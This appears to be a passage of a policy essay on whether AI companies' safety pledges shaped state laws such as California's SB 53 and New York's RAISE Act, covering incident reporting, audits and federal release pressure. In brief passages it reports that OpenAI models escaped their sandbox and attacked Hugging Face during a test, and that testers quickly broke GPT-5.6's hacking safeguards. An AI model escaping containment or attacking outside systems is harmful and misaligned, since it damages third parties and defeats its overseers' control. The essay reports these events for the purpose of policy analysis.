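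New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same size thresholds and also requires published frameworks and reports on models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but the reports will be exempt from New York's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November.

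Illinois went further on outside checks in July 2026, when its governor signed the first state law to require yearly independent audits of AI developers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. The law starts in 2027. Illinois had therefore already enacted an audit requirement when six companies promised President Trump in September that they would hire outside auditors. Amodei and Altman had also each promised earlier that month to admit outside evaluators. The September accord may have sped up the move toward outside checks or spread it to other companies, but it did not start it.

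### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk for hacking under its Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level.

The Midas Project, the group behind the tracker of the Seoul commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53, which OpenAI disputes (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune). The framework requires extra safeguards for models with high hacking ability, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have these in place before release.

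OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that kind of autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had agreed. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any doubtful wording before the release.

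A company can weaken an enforceable promise by interpreting the text in its own favor, much as the employers Edelman studied did with civil rights law. OpenAI's interpretation may be correct, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. But SB 53 turned a complaint about a broken promise into a possible legal violation, which gave OpenAI a stronger reason to answer the complaint in detail.

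xAI's record suggests that legal duties do not change conduct automatically. In July 2026, a year after the company had released Grok 4 without a model card, the Midas Project argued that it might have broken SB 53 by releasing Grok 4.5 without a transparency report.

### Pressure from the federal government

A June 2026 executive order set up a "voluntary framework" that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order says it does not require licensing, but calls the framework a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

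The government had already exercised its power over Anthropic's releases without such a framework. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government issued an export-control directive on national security grounds (Faegre Drinker, 2026), and Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

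In late June, before Anthropic's models returned, OpenAI announced that the government had asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. It first gave the model only to "trusted partners". In testing before the public launch, the UK's AI Security Institute took only hours to find methods that broke the model's hacking safeguards across the board. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before the launch on 9 July. The testing changed the product, but it is hard to say why the testing happened. OpenAI had promised outside testing in 2023 and had worked with the British institute for years, but it had also just seen the government take a rival's models off the market.

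From June 2026, a developer that calls its testing or a delay voluntary may also be trying to avoid an order. OpenAI may have had this motive when it delayed Astra that summer, even though it followed its own written rule.

### Customers, liability, security and rivals

Customers give developers a strong reason to test for everyday faults but much less reason to test for rare disasters. Members of Responsible Care faced similarly uneven incentives.

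Fear of lawsuits can encourage testing, but it can also discourage a company from recording bad results. SB 53 added little to this fear. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had dropped liability provisions after industry lobbying.

Security failures have been a clearer cause of change. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack resulted from how OpenAI ran a test. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI disclosed its part days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. In August, several state attorneys general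 wrote to OpenAI about the attack (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

Competition can strengthen or weaken safety practices. It raised the standard when Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access for outside evaluators. But it also shortens test schedules. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it warned that without the law, companies could face growing incentives to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs".

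Anthropic also said that the law would formalize what it and many other developers already did, and Amodei told KQED the same. If so, a study of Anthropic before and after January 2026 might find no change even if SB 53 worked, because the law would work by stopping the company from cutting back on these practices later. Pledges could also prevent cutbacks, but less effectively, since a company can abandon them without a penalty.

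### Forerunners of law or substitutes for it

The White House pledge was designed to be temporary. Wang and colleagues note that companies said they intended to keep it until regulations on the same issues came into force.

There is good evidence that some of the content of those regulations came from the pledges. SB 53's opening findings say that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. The office of state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Under SB 53, as under the Seoul text, companies are expected to set out thresholds for dangerous abilities, the safeguards they will apply and the role of outsiders.

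However, California's SB 53 leaves out the strongest Seoul promise, which was not to release a model whose risks the company cannot control. The law could hold a company to that promise only if the company had kept it in its own framework, and by mid-2026 the four leading developers had all weakened their versions of the promise.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. The industry's existing practice became the legal standard, which would fit Edelman's theory, but the veto message is not evidence that the pledges made a stronger law seem unnecessary.

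OpenAI's lobbying in 2025 is the best evidence of an attempt to substitute other commitments for state rules. The company asked California to treat developers as compliant with those rules if they had joined certain other frameworks. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the pseudonymous critic nomadsvagabonds, objected that this would strip the state's rules of their independent authority. California accepted only a narrow version, which lets a company follow a federal standard instead of the state's incident-reporting rules if the standard is at least about as strict. A company that fails to meet that standard still violates state law.

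A year later OpenAI wanted California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. One expert suspected that tougher rules would also protect OpenAI's lead over smaller competitors (Fortune, 2026). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September the company backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require leading developers to give outside evaluators access. Companies that saw pledges purely as a way to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for it, though OpenAI may have preferred one federal law to several state ones.

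It is harder to judge whether the pledges delayed federal law. Congress has still not passed a general law on testing frontier models, but the Trump administration doubted the risks and might have opposed one even without the pledges. Meanwhile, states have returned to the audit requirements that California abandoned. Besides the Illinois law, a proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).
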